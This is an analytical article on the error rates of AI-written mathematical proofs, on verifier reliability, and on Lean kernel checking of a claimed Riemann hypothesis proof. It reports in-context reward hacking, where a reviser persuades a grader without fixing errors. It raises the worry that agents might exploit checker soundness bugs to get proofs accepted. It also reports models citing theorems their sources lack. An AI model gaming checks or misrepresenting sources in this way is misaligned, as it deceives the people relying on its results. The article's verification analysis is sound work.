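Even an accurate verifier can accept more wrong proofs than correct ones if few of the candidates are correct. For example, a hypothetical verifier that accepts 95 per cent of correct proofs and 10 per cent of wrong ones would, on average, accept more wrong proofs than correct ones from a pool of 2,000 if 190 or fewer were correct.

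| | 20% of candidates correct | 5% of candidates correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 380 of 400 | 95 of 100 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 160 of 1,600 | 190 of 1,900 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are correct | 70% | 33% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. In general, if a share q of the candidates is correct and the checker accepts correct proofs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

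qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by a/b, which is 9.5 for this checker. If one candidate in twenty is correct, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 1 to 2. With the same starting odds, for 99 per cent of accepted proofs to be correct, the checker could accept only about one in 2,000 wrong proofs.

Hard2Verify shows the same effect with real verifiers. GPT-5 accepted 46 of the dataset's solutions, and 78 per cent of those were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected just one correct solution, but it accepted 106 in total, and only 39 per cent of those were correct. In that dataset, 21 per cent of the solutions are correct. The share is likely to be far lower for famous open problems, where most attempts fail. A low share of correct candidates may also help explain why fewer than a third of Aletheia's answers to open problems posed by the mathematician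 Paul Erdős were correct.

Now suppose that the problem is beyond the model altogether. It writes 50 wrong proofs, and the system keeps any that passes. If the invented checker judges each proof independently, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

The user then sees one proof with the checker's approval and may never learn about the other 49. With GPT-5's false acceptance rate from Hard2Verify, the probability would still be about 96 per cent. Keeping it below 1 per cent would require a checker that accepts at most about one wrong proof in 5,000. The probability would be lower if all 50 proofs made the same mistake, since the checker would then tend to accept or reject them together.

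Limiting the number of attempts therefore matters for accuracy as well as cost. Extra attempts help when the Generator is capable of finding a correct proof, but otherwise they only increase the chance that a wrong proof is accepted. Anyone judging an accepted proof should ask how many candidates came before it.

Revision may make the Verifier's acceptance even less informative, because the Reviser can address an objection without fixing the underlying error. If the Verifier flags a bound as unjustified, the Reviser might find a valid argument or write a more persuasive false one, and the Verifier could accept either. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* treats disagreement between the automatic grader and human graders as a possible sign of "in-context reward hacking", in which a model adjusts its text to get a better grade during a single task, without further training.

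### Why a second opinion adds less than it seems

One remedy is to check the proof several times and accept it only if it passes every time. If the checks were independent, two runs of the hypothetical checker would both accept a wrong proof only 1 per cent of the time, and three runs only 0.1 per cent.

Similar models are unlikely to give independent verdicts. They are trained on much the same mathematical writing and may all mistake the same false but familiar-looking claim for a known result. A second run of the same model may mostly repeat the first verdict. Suppose that 5 per cent of wrong proofs contain an error that no model of this kind detects, and that each of the other wrong proofs passes a check about 5.3 per cent of the time, so that the overall false acceptance rate stays at 10 per cent. The table shows how many of the accepted proofs would be correct if 5 per cent of the candidates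 were correct.

| Checks that must all approve | Fully independent checks | Checks with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 83% | 47% |
| 3 | 98% | 47% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 39% |

In the right-hand column, two checks remove nearly all the wrong proofs that the models can reject, so a third removes almost no more. By the tenth, the extra checks have rejected so many correct proofs that an accepted proof is less likely to be correct than one accepted after two.

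Pandit and colleagues found a similar limit when they had a small verifier, gpt-oss-20B, mark the same steps many times with little reasoning and took a majority vote. Up to 16 votes brought no meaningful improvement, although voting should have removed most of the errors if they had been independent. Letting a model reason longer in a single check worked much better, raising gpt-oss-120B's score on a measure that combines its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps from 61 to 75. Pandit and colleagues suggest that one careful reading works better than several hurried ones because steps have to be checked in order.

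Varying the checks should also help. Luong and Mirrokni recommend asking a model to prove or refute a statement in the same request, so that the wording does not push it towards one answer. Another model could try to prove a lemma without seeing the first proof, or test it on small cases by computer. These checks can still share a mistaken definition, but they are less likely to fail at the same line for the same reason. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports that when Google researchers used Gemini on open research problems, they added a long chain of verification calls and then had human experts check the results.

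### Masullo's 940 pages

Verifiers can be very useful even if their approval is weak evidence. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude were usually better at judging the steps of a solution than at writing correct ones, so a checker may not need to be as strong as the best prover.

On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) called it a proposed proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been studying it for months and given extensive feedback, and Vakil thought it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to spend another year polishing the text and showing it to more experts, but Vakil released it early and asked people to check it, formalise it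 and fill any small gaps.

About eight hours later, Vakil added an update, quoted by Torres, saying that several people had reported problems in the proof, "identified with the assistance of different AI models". According to the news agency IANS (2026), Vakil said the problems would have to be resolved before the proof could be accepted.

An expert needs a good deal of preparation even to start looking for a gap in Masullo's argument. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) describes how Masullo tried to extend a formula that the mathematician Alain Connes proved in 1998. The formula relates the primes to the zeros of the zeta function but covers only finitely many primes at a time. Masullo split the calculation into pieces, one for each way a number can behave at each prime, and argued that nearly all of them contribute nothing. The last step used an unusually coarse way of measuring distance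 between functions, under which only zeros within a narrow strip around the line with real part ½ would count. Since the strip could be made as narrow as one liked, every zero would have to lie on the line.

With models' help, people found problems in hours that experts had either missed during months of reading or had not seen as signs that the approach was failing. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) reports that Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps and had hoped to fix them during the extra year. Some of the reported problems may have been among those gaps.

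This episode doesn't give an error rate for the models. Neither Torres nor IANS reports how many objections were mistaken, or whether the models read all 940 pages or only the parts people gave them. Many people were also searching at once, and each could choose a model and a chapter. But false alarms matter much less in this kind of search than in an automatic loop, because a mathematician can read the passage a model points to and decide whether the objection is right. One confirmed gap is enough to show that the argument is incomplete, even if the models also raised twenty false objections. If the models had found nothing in those eight hours, nobody would have had a passage to check, and the case for the proof would still have rested mainly on Conrad's reading.

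## How often AI proofs released without review were wrong

Brian Conrad had spent months reading Masullo's draft before Vakil posted it. But many AI proofs are released before any competent person has read them through, and this section calls those proofs "unreviewed". The evidence from 2026 comes mainly from three projects. In two of them, Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems and the First Proof trials, experts graded the models' proofs, so the results suggest how many errors readers would have encountered if nobody had checked. In the third, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts and left much of the checking until afterwards.

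### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Early in 2026, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all of the roughly 700 problems that the database marked as open, so nobody could pick problems to suit the model.

Feng and colleagues report that human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of Aletheia's answers, all of which Aletheia's own Verifier had approved. The graders found 137 of them (68.5 per cent) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 (31.5 per cent) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5 per cent of the 200) solved the problem that Erdős had meant to pose.

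The 50 answers in between were valid proofs of easier problems than the ones intended. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that some problems in the database had stayed open because of ambiguous wording or scattered literature. Suppose an entry asks whether a certain set of whole numbers can be infinite, but whoever typed it in left out the word "positive". A model that finds an infinite set of negative numbers has correctly answered the question as written but told mathematicians nothing useful. A checker who follows only the logic will pass such a proof, so catching the mistake takes someone who knows why the question was interesting.

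By Feng and colleagues' count, eight of the 13 problems with good answers already had solutions in the literature, and Aletheia's solutions to the other five were seemingly new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits Aletheia with solving four problems on its own. Such counts can fall if someone finds an earlier solution.

DeepMind had people grade its 200 answers before it announced anything, which spared outside readers the 137 flawed ones. If it had released them all without review, more than two-thirds would have been wrong.

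### First Proof

The first batch of First Proof problems, in February 2026, was tested too informally to give a reliable error rate. The organisers posted encrypted answers to their ten questions in advance, but the teams ran their own models and nobody checked how much human help the models had. The verdicts came from an online discussion. *First Proof* (2026) describes ten questions as too few for a benchmark.

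OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts about five that held up after expert review. PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success* reports that another looked correct at first, but experts later decided it was wrong. About half of OpenAI's attempts therefore failed, compared with a quarter of the answers from Aletheia, which left four problems blank. The share of wrong proofs depends a great deal on how readily a system returns no answer.

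*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test, run from late May to early June. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty experts then refereed the solutions blind, under code names, with at least two referees for each solution.

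One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and combine the results. Two relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro as well, and Princeton's used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ETH Zurich and Aarhus harness gave no answer to one problem because of a technical fault, so there were 39 solutions in all.

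| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The organisers counted the first two grades as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed and 22 (56 per cent) failed. A solution was graded as needing only minor revisions if any gap was so easy to fix that the referee would not need to see the correction. Many of the solutions with this grade had sound mathematics but failed to credit earlier work.

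Four of the failed solutions included an admission that they were incomplete, and a fifth began with one but then mostly read as if the problem were solved. Without those five, 17 of the remaining 34 failed, or 50 per cent. The Princeton team reported that timeouts had corrupted its run, and if we leave out that system altogether, 13 of 29 failed, or 45 per cent. All three figures are defensible, and they come from a single small experiment with complete records.

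UCLA's harness cost about forty times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone but passed on the same number of problems. The ETH Zurich and Aarhus harness did better, with six passes from nine answers. One of the six was a proof about a randomly disturbed heat equation, a problem that had taken the human authors four to five weeks to settle. The proof used a different approach from theirs, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

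### What went wrong in the rejected proofs

The solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and the hard step only briefly. In at least eight of the 22 failures, the hard step relied on a citation that did not support it. For example, ChatGPT's attempt at a geometry problem contributed by Larry Guth attributed a theorem to an earlier paper of his that does not contain it. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and the steps that followed it were easy and correct.

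On a problem about weighted coin tosses, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both relied on two lemmas that they attributed to published work, but the sources did not contain them. The referees built a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas. They also noted that a slightly weaker form of the same lemma in ChatGPT's solution would give a conjecture that is still open and probably at least as hard as the original problem. Both attempts used GPT-5.5 Pro, and they made nearly the same mistake.

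Other errors were harder to see. For the heat equation, ChatGPT cited a real result but stated that it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that it can fail on a set of measure zero. The difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

A few failures were much cruder. The Princeton system twice tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. On Guth's problem it wrote two inequalities that cannot hold at every scale, because doubling every length multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32. In another solution it invented a definition and cited in support a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting.

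A verifier model that reads only the text of a proof can catch the scaling error but not the invented theorem attributed to Guth, because the rest of the argument follows from that theorem. Catching it requires opening the cited paper. The harnesses attempted to check citations, but many bad ones got through. A twelve-page solution, the longest the rules allowed, might cite ten results, which an expert can look up in an afternoon. Doing the same for a natural-language proof of several hundred pages could take weeks.

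The third batch, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems, and the organisers changed the scoring. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, explains that a wrong solution could now lose points, while a blank page or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. The penalty reflects the time a referee wastes on a wrong proof. Because it also encourages systems to withhold doubtful proofs, *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the second and third batches into one success rate.

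### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI had chosen the problems, about 4,000 in all. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that about half the results were unverified at release. According to the company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release drew protests, including one from the Association for Human Mathematics, which objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

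*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke down the claims four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned in its notes for the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

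OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in the first manuscript, and the other two had used the construction from that argument. When a model writes hundreds of papers and cites its own unreviewed results, one false lemma can invalidate several papers.

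By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones, using OpenAI's public history file for the collection. They say repairs on this scale are normal in frontier mathematics. They may well be right, but the count was made after four days, so it mostly covers the faults that were quickest to find.

Dividing these numbers by 722 gives a withdrawal rate of 0.4 per cent, or 2.4 per cent with the repairs included. Both rates would be excellent if experts had read all 722 manuscripts closely, but they can hardly have done so in four days, and the calculation counts any error that nobody has looked for as a correct step.

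The number of manuscripts with known faults is roughly the total number of manuscripts multiplied by the share that contain a fault, the share that someone has read closely, and the chance that a close reader notices the fault. Only the total and the number with known faults are available. The table shows what the true fault rates would be if readers caught 80 per cent of the faults in the manuscripts they read, an invented figure that may be too high.

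| Share of manuscripts read closely | Share with any fault | Share with a fatal fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 25% | 12% | 2% |
| 10% | 29% | 5% |

The calculation treats each repaired proof as one manuscript and assumes that people read a random sample, but mathematicians probably started with the most famous problems and those in their own fields. A model's proofs of famous conjectures may be worse than average because the problems are harder, or better because OpenAI had checked them more carefully. Counting the three withdrawals as three faults also exaggerates the number of separate faults, since they had a single cause. Choosing a row of the table requires knowing how much of the collection experts have read.

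### Why there is no single error rate

Failure rates in these projects ranged from 0.4 per cent to 93.5 per cent, if we count an Erdős answer as a failure unless it solved the problem as intended. The range mostly reflects what the projects chose to count, and very little of it reflects how good the models were. Some of those choices raise the failure rate and others lower it.

Developers do not always say how many attempts they made. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems on 1 August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had given the cost of each success, less than $2,000, but not how many other problems it had spent as much on without finding a solution. All ten solutions came with Lean proofs, so the missing number has little bearing on whether they are correct. But readers need it to judge the next proof from the same model, because ten successes out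 of ten would justify much more confidence than ten out of a thousand.

The October release did include the number of problems attempted. OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000, or 9 per cent, which Leech and colleagues contrast with 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. But the share of wrong proofs can't be calculated from this success rate, because it depends on what the model produced for the other 3,600 problems. If the model reported that it had failed on most of them, its unfiltered proofs would be quite trustworthy. If it wrote a false proof for each one and OpenAI then filtered these out, at least nine in ten of its unfiltered proofs would be wrong.

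The failure rate depends just as much on the choice of problems. The contributors to First Proof's second batch tried their problems beforehand on several public models, including GPT-5.5 at its higher settings and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to 30 minutes each. None of those models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers kept. The failure rate of about half therefore applies to problems just beyond what leading models could do a month earlier. The same systems would have failed less often on ordinary lemmas and presumably more often on famous conjectures.

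The count also depends on what "wrong" means. If any fault makes a proof wrong, OpenAI's 14 repaired manuscripts count as wrong along with the three withdrawn ones, as do some of the First Proof solutions that passed with minor revisions. If only proofs beyond repair are wrong, the three First Proof solutions that needed major revisions no longer count. Whether a repairable proof is wrong or unfinished depends on who has to repair it. One of the three solutions needing major revisions, on operator algebras, had the right approach, but a referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it.

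Models also improved quickly. Aletheia attempted the Erdős problems early in the year, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted the second First Proof batch at the end of May, and the October manuscripts came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released. Aletheia's 68.5 per cent therefore should not be applied to a proof from December. The fall from 68.5 per cent to 2.4 per cent does not measure that improvement, because graders had examined all 200 of Aletheia's answers but nobody had examined all of OpenAI's manuscripts.

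None of the First Proof solutions was long. If a system writes sound twelve-page proofs half the time and its errors are independent, a 120-page proof would be sound about once in a thousand attempts. Checking each piece along the way could improve those odds, but a 50 per cent record on short proofs seems too weak to justify believing a long one that nobody has read.

### Errors in human papers

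There is no good error rate for human mathematics to compare with these figures. By September 2024, authors in all subjects had withdrawn more than 14,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv, well under 1 per cent of the total, for reasons that included policy breaches as well as serious errors. OpenAI's withdrawal rate after one day was about the same. The similarity means very little, because both rates depend on whether anyone noticed a mistake and whether the author acted on it.

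People can also take many years to notice errors in a proof. Retraction Watch's *Weekend Reads* (2022) lists a mathematician who withdrew a preprint 24 years after submitting it. Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem stood for about a decade, even though the problem was famous enough to attract readers. The number of known faults in the October manuscripts will presumably keep rising for years if people continue to read them.

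Formalisation gives better evidence. The work on the Kepler conjecture and the finite simple groups showed that long human proofs often contain errors too, though both theorems held. But specialists had already checked these proofs for years, so we can learn little from them about how often a mathematician's first draft is wrong.

The second First Proof batch came close to a direct comparison of human and AI proofs. A human expert refereed each contributor's own solution before the test began, and some contributors revised theirs as a result, so not all the human proofs were clean at the first attempt. However, Abouzaid and colleagues do not grade the human proofs on the four-point scale, and each referee was someone the author had suggested. Only people who already had a proof could contribute, so the record leaves out mathematicians who tried a problem and failed.

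## What computer checking established about the Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. No referee had seen it, and nobody could have read its 17 million lines of Lean in any useful time. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They based this on four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on his blog Xena eight days before the release.

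1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid by the rules of Lean's logic?

Buzzard wrote the post because many of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean code. He thought the code was strong evidence that a paper was right, but only after someone had done the tests, and nobody had done them for many of the OpenAI papers. Some people took the code as certain proof. Others thought it meant little, because Lean had recently had a serious bug and AI systems are known to game tests.

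People ran the computer checks on the Riemann proof within about a day. The most detailed record comes from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who ran the checks with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists each test with its result and, for most, the time it finished.

### The statement

Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge did not have to write one. It is two lines long and has five parts.

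| In Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

Textbooks do not mention the condition that s is not 1. The zeta function goes to infinity at s = 1, but a function in Lean needs a value at every point, so Mathlib assigns one. The condition stops that value from affecting the theorem.

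A mistake in these two lines would be fairly easy to spot. Without the condition on trivial zeros, for instance, the statement would be false, because the zeta function is zero at −2. A mistake in the definition of `riemannZeta` would be worse. If someone had defined it as a function that is never zero, the statement would be trivially true, and every later test would still have passed. Only people who understand the mathematics can rule this out. According to the joint statement, experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's version. They also had no proof of the hypothesis at the time that might have depended on an error in the definition.

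The library might still have come with a doctored copy of Mathlib. Sutherland compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files the library used, and 378 from other libraries, with the official copies. Every file was identical byte for byte.

Alpöge's main file contains five theorems. The communities certified only the original Riemann hypothesis, but Sutherland's log also covers the other four, including the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions.

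### Compiling 175,187 files

To compile a file, Lean reads it, runs the instructions that build each proof, passes the finished proofs to the kernel and saves the results. If the proof of even one lemma fails, Lean reports an error. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error, finishing at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the following afternoon, dozens of people had reported the same result.

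Compiling would have exposed a broken proof or a missing file. It also showed that the code did not depend on anything peculiar to Alpöge's computer. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a Lean project records the exact versions of Lean and any libraries it uses, so that others can compile it independently. Without that record, compilation might fail only because someone had since renamed a theorem in Mathlib.

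Compiling a stranger's Lean code is risky because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation and could delete files or tamper with the results. Buzzard therefore compiles AI-written code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts all unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and recommends tests for them that would also catch deliberate cheating.

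### Hidden assumptions and disguised statements

Lean code can compile without proving the theorem it states. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. People use it to sketch an argument before filling in the details, and Lean compiles the code with a warning. An author can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A single line in one of the 175,187 files could have declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, and the final theorem would have followed immediately.

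The command `#print axioms` exposes both. It traces a theorem back through everything it uses and lists the axioms at the bottom. For each of the five theorems, Sutherland got no axioms beyond the three that are standard in Lean:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: we can pick an element from anything we know is not empty.
- `Quot.sound`: if we decide to treat certain objects as equivalent, they become equal in the new structure, as 1/2 and 2/4 do among fractions.

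Mathematicians rely on all three axioms, mostly without noticing. A `sorry` anywhere in the argument would have added another axiom to the list, as would a step that trusted the result of a compiled program, which Lean also permits. Because the list contains only these three, the Riemann proof, unlike Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, doesn't depend on calculations done outside the kernel.

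Someone could cheat more subtly by using Lean's custom notation to make the displayed name `RiemannHypothesis` mean something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short separate file, called the challenge, that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Two programs then compared the challenge with what Alpöge's library had proved. One was comparator, the standard tool for this, and the other was a special mode of a checker called con-leche, whose developers had written the comparison independently. Both confirmed that the library proves exactly Mathlib's statement.

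### Whether the proof is valid

The kernel checks proofs during compilation, but it then shares memory with any programs the author has included. One of these programs could add a theorem that the kernel never checked. A tool called leanchecker guards against this by running all the saved results through the kernel again. It rechecked all 175,187 files and rejected nothing.

Someone could also forge the saved files, so for the strictest test, a tool exports the whole proof as plain data in Lean's basic logical language. Other programs then check that data. The data cannot run commands, so malicious code in the original files can't interfere. The exported Riemann proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes and contains about 1.47 million definitions and theorems, including those it uses from Mathlib. Several checkers have accepted it.

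| Checker | Who wrote it | Sutherland's result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers, in C++ | Accepted every compiled file; still working on the export |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey, in Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, in Lean | Accepted every compiled file |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner, in Lean | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |

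These were the results at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release. According to the joint statement, the official kernel, con-ron (a Rust version of con-leche) and several other checkers later accepted the export too.

Not every check succeeded on the first attempt. In five files, lean4lean stopped at its step limit, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest release of Lean declined to give a verdict because they didn't support one type of definition in the proof. Neither had found an error, and a checker should decline when it can't handle something. Sutherland then used a newer version of con-leche that supported that type of definition.

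Claude was involved in nearly all of this work. It helped Alpöge find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used it to run the tests. Having to trust Claude for the result would be a serious problem, but nobody has to, because the official kernel predates all of this work and Bailey wrote nanoda separately. Sutherland also published the export, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks with a program of their choice.

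### Why length stops mattering

The kernel checks one theorem at a time. Each theorem's proof may use earlier theorems only if the kernel has already accepted them, and only with all their conditions. This rule applies whether the earlier theorem is in the previous file or 170,000 files back.

According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the argument for Fermat's Last Theorem in Anthropic's code works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. Other mathematicians had already formally proved the theorem for every odd prime exponent below 37, which covers the smaller cases. Lean would have rejected the proof of the full theorem if those cases had been missing.

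If the kernel's rules are sound and its program follows them correctly, the kernel will reject a wrong step wherever it occurs. The risk of accepting a wrong proof therefore does not grow with the proof's length, as it does for natural-language proofs, or with the number of attempts, as it does with a verifier model.

So nobody has to trust the 17 million lines or the model that wrote them. For a proof that has passed the comparator test, the Lean manual lists what people still have to trust:

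- Lean's logic
- the kernel's implementation of it
- comparator itself
- the sandbox
- the statement in the challenge file

None of this gets longer when the proof does, although a theorem about more complicated objects needs more definitions. The challenge file for the Riemann proof, exported with everything it depends on, is 351 megabytes, or about 0.6 per cent of the size of the full proof. All of it except the five statements comes from Lean and its existing libraries.

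### If the checker is faulty

So much depends on the checker that an error in it could be disastrous. A single soundness bug, a mistake that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, may be enough to prove anything, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the first in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming error and that Lean's logic was sound.

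These discoveries raised the worry that an AI agent might look for a bug to exploit instead of doing the mathematics. Such a trick would be hard to notice among millions of lines. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the worry theoretical so far because he has not seen an agent try this unprompted. But developers reward agents for proofs that the kernel accepts, so it would be unwise to rely on agents not trying it.

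One precaution is to use several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since these are unlikely to share the same mistake. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The false proof that had just revealed the Lean bug had also passed nanoda, an independent checker.

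According to de Moura's account, published two days later, the false proof got past both programs only because each had a different, unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed its bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof. A researcher at OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. But these bugs came from a deliberate search, so there is little evidence of how often a second checker would stop a false proof that someone was trying to pass off as real.

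Checkers can also share mistakes, much as verifier models do. Carneiro had copied part of lean4lean's design from the official kernel, and lean4lean had the same bug. Passing both is therefore a less independent check of a proof than passing the official kernel and nanoda. Developers now test 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, using valid proofs that a checker should accept and invalid ones it should reject. Checkers are ranked first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

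### Checkers with a proof of their own

Only a proof can show that a checker rejects every trick, because testing covers just the known ones. Carneiro has been working on such a proof for years. His *Lean4Lean* (2024) described a checker that could handle all of Mathlib and a proof that parts of the checker were correct. This work was still incomplete when the bugs appeared in July 2026, so Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, looked for a faster approach.

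He first had Claude build a checker that justified each of its steps by constructing a small proof in set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, so he gave it up. The alternative, which became con-leche, was to prove the checker correct once, so that it has nothing extra to do when it checks a proof.

The proof that con-leche is sound interprets everything in Lean as a set. In Lean's logic, every object has a type. The number 3 has the type of natural numbers, and a proof's type is the statement it proves.

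1. Interpret each type as a set, and each object of that type as an element of the set.
2. Under this interpretation, a false statement becomes the empty set, because it has no proofs.
3. Show that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, all of them fit the interpretation.
4. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, that proof would have to be an element of the empty set, which is impossible.

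Claude wrote both the checker, con-leche, and this proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The official kernel checked the proof that its replacement, con-leche, is sound, so a bug in the official kernel could in principle have let through a faulty soundness proof. Even then, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would go undetected only if con-leche actually had a bug and the false proof exploited it while also passing nanoda and the official kernel.

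Con-leche still depends on a compiler, which turns its code into machine instructions, and on routines for arithmetic with very large numbers. Either could have bugs. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language with its own compiler. He then used a verification tool, Aeneas, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both languages' compilers, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such bugs.

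### What Lean's logic takes for granted

The soundness proof for con-leche assumes that set theory contains no contradiction. Some assumption of this kind was unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

Hales approaches Lean's reliability through its history. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of the time by considering the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. Mathematicians developed two ways to avoid it. Ernst Zermelo wrote axioms that do not allow such a set, and these were later developed into ZFC, the system most mathematicians now take as their foundation. The other approach was type theory, in which Russell's definition is a grammatical error, and Lean uses a modern form of it. To reassure mathematicians who are used to sets, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin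 Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a type theory closely related to Lean's and back.

The translation back needs slightly more than ZFC, because it also uses inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, start from the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. The two systems could still prove different theorems, but Bresolin and Mamino show that they prove exactly the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be expressed in this language.

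A valid Lean proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from ZFC plus the assumption that some very large sets exist. The hypothesis is then true even if those sets don't exist, as long as assuming them leads to no contradiction. If it were false, the zeta function would have a nontrivial zero off the critical line, and a long enough calculation could confirm this. ZFC can reproduce any finite calculation, so it could prove the hypothesis false, which would contradict the Lean proof.

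Some mathematicians had doubts about Lean's version of type theory, especially its rules for types whose definitions refer to themselves inside other types. The first bug of the summer was in the code for these rules. Breitner thought the theory behind them was plausible and that mistakes were more likely in the code's complicated bookkeeping. The proof about con-leche addresses both concerns because it covers the logic and the program.

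### What the checking costs

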